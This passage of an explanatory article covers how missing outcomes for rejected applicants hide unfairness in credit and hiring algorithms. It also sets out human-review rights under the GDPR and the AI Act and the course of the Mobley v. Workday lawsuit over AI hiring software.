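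If someone has recorded rejected applicants as defaulters, the model will instead learn that zero months is a sign of default. The lender should fix the conversion, correct the old records and remove any assumed outcomes before it retrains. Retraining may be unnecessary in this example, because the scorecard gave the right points for the figure it received.

When the model itself causes the problem, the lender can look for another model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap between groups. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a way to search for one. The paper applies it to COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest, whose average predicted risk was 0.194 higher for Black defendants than for white ones. Among simple models that performed within 1% of COMPAS on the training data, the gap ranged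 from 0.120 down to −0.060 (a negative gap means a higher average predicted risk for white defendants). The data left out defendants who had stayed in jail, so the comparison doesn't cover everyone a court would assess with such a model.

### Monitoring when outcomes are missing

After the repair, the lender can watch figures that are available before loans mature, such as the share of blank fields, the acceptance rate for each group, and how many people appeal and win. A sudden rise in zeros for "months in job" would suggest that the fault has returned.

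Hiring software's overall averages can look balanced even if it selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study, gives this example in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. She recommends that employers require their software suppliers to report selection rates for each position and group. She also recommends that employers advance a small random sample of candidates the software would reject.

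Group error rates are harder to monitor. Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 600 people in each would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 500 | 200 |
| Accepted and repaid | 450 | 180 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 150 | 420 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants accepted | 75% | 30% |

The lender can't see the last two rows. Among its borrowers, 90% of each group repaid, so it seems to treat the groups equally. It can't detect the 45-point gap in the last row because its repayment data covers only accepted applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the measured gap is always zero when the lender calculates it from accepted applicants alone.

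The lender could use a model to predict the missing outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 30% of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid. That is right for group A, but the true figure for group B is 52.5%. The lender would then estimate that it accepted 180 of 420 creditworthy applicants in group B, or 43%, and that the gap was 32 points.

The same prediction would also make group B look less creditworthy than it is. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* gives a formula for this distortion:

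estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀)

The gap is the difference between the groups' overall repayment rates. For each group, r is the share of applicants rejected and ε is the average prediction error for those applicants. The true gap is zero, since 60% of each group would repay. For group B, r is 0.8 and ε is −0.225, and for group A ε is zero, so the estimated gap is 0.8 × −0.225 = −0.18. The lender would wrongly conclude that group B's repayment rate is 18 points lower than group A's. The distortion grows with the rejection rate, because the lender has to predict more of the outcomes.

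The paper also simulates lending to test what happens when an algorithm is designed to reduce a gap it can't measure properly. An algorithm that optimized only for profit left an average gap of 38 points between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants it accepted. Three others were designed to limit the gap but measured it only among accepted applicants, and left gaps of 30 to 41 points. The paper's own method, which predicts the missing outcomes and accepts some riskier applicants to improve those predictions, reduced the gap to 3 points but earned considerably less than the other four. Its guarantees require overlap, which a lender with a strict cut-off doesn't have.

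Coston and colleagues found a similar problem using 7,414 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They compared the average predicted risk of applicants from disadvantaged regions with that of everyone else. The bank knew about defaults only for the 44.9% of applications that led to a loan, so the researchers simulated decisions and outcomes from models fitted to its records. For every method they tried, the gap looked smaller when they evaluated models only on applicants with loans than it was among all applicants. Predicting the missing outcomes gave better results, but this assumes overlap and outcomes missing at random. A random trial is a safer basis for monitoring because it provides real outcomes from each group.

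### Rights to a human review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

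A company can't avoid its duties under Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every automated recommendation. European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. But Article 22 doesn't require the reviewer to form a view before seeing the score.

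Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override its output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are now due to start in December 2027. They concern how an organisation supervises a system and don't in themselves give a rejected applicant a right to appeal.

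American law gives loan applicants no general right to have a person review a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in a credit bureau's file, and the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days. A dispute wouldn't help the nurse, because the zero was in the lender's own system.

### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants can also go to court. In a closely watched American case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use for recruitment. Mobley, who filed the suit in 2023, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He and the plaintiffs who later joined him claim that the software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this. It told HR Dive, a trade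 publication, that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its tools consider only job qualifications.

According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says some employers told her she didn't meet a job's minimum requirement when she did. No court has established that this happened or that software caused it. If both are true, those rejections were processing errors.

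The judge, Rita Lin, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), had to treat Mobley's factual allegations as true, because at that stage a court decides only whether a claim is plausible enough to continue. Her main rulings so far concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it was an employment agency or that it intended its tools to discriminate. |
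| May 2025 | The court could notify other applicants about the age claim and let them join it. |
| March 2026 | The federal law against age discrimination covers job applicants as well as employees. |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law could continue, even for people who live elsewhere. The judge dismissed one claim about race and another about Workday's own hiring. |

None of these rulings settles whether the software discriminated against anyone. Lin has not yet decided whether to certify a class action, although ITPro reported that the court would hear one. The plaintiffs asked her to certify the class in September 2026, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. They rely on disparate impact, so they must show that the tools put some groups at a disadvantage but need not prove that anyone intended it, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris'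 *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse certification and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. The company argues that each employer sets up the software differently, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of those people's applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027.

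Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's argument that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A better test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants to similar jobs, with and without the features.

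Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case don't include it. To compare rejection rates by age, someone would have to collect applicants' ages or estimate them, for example from their graduation years.
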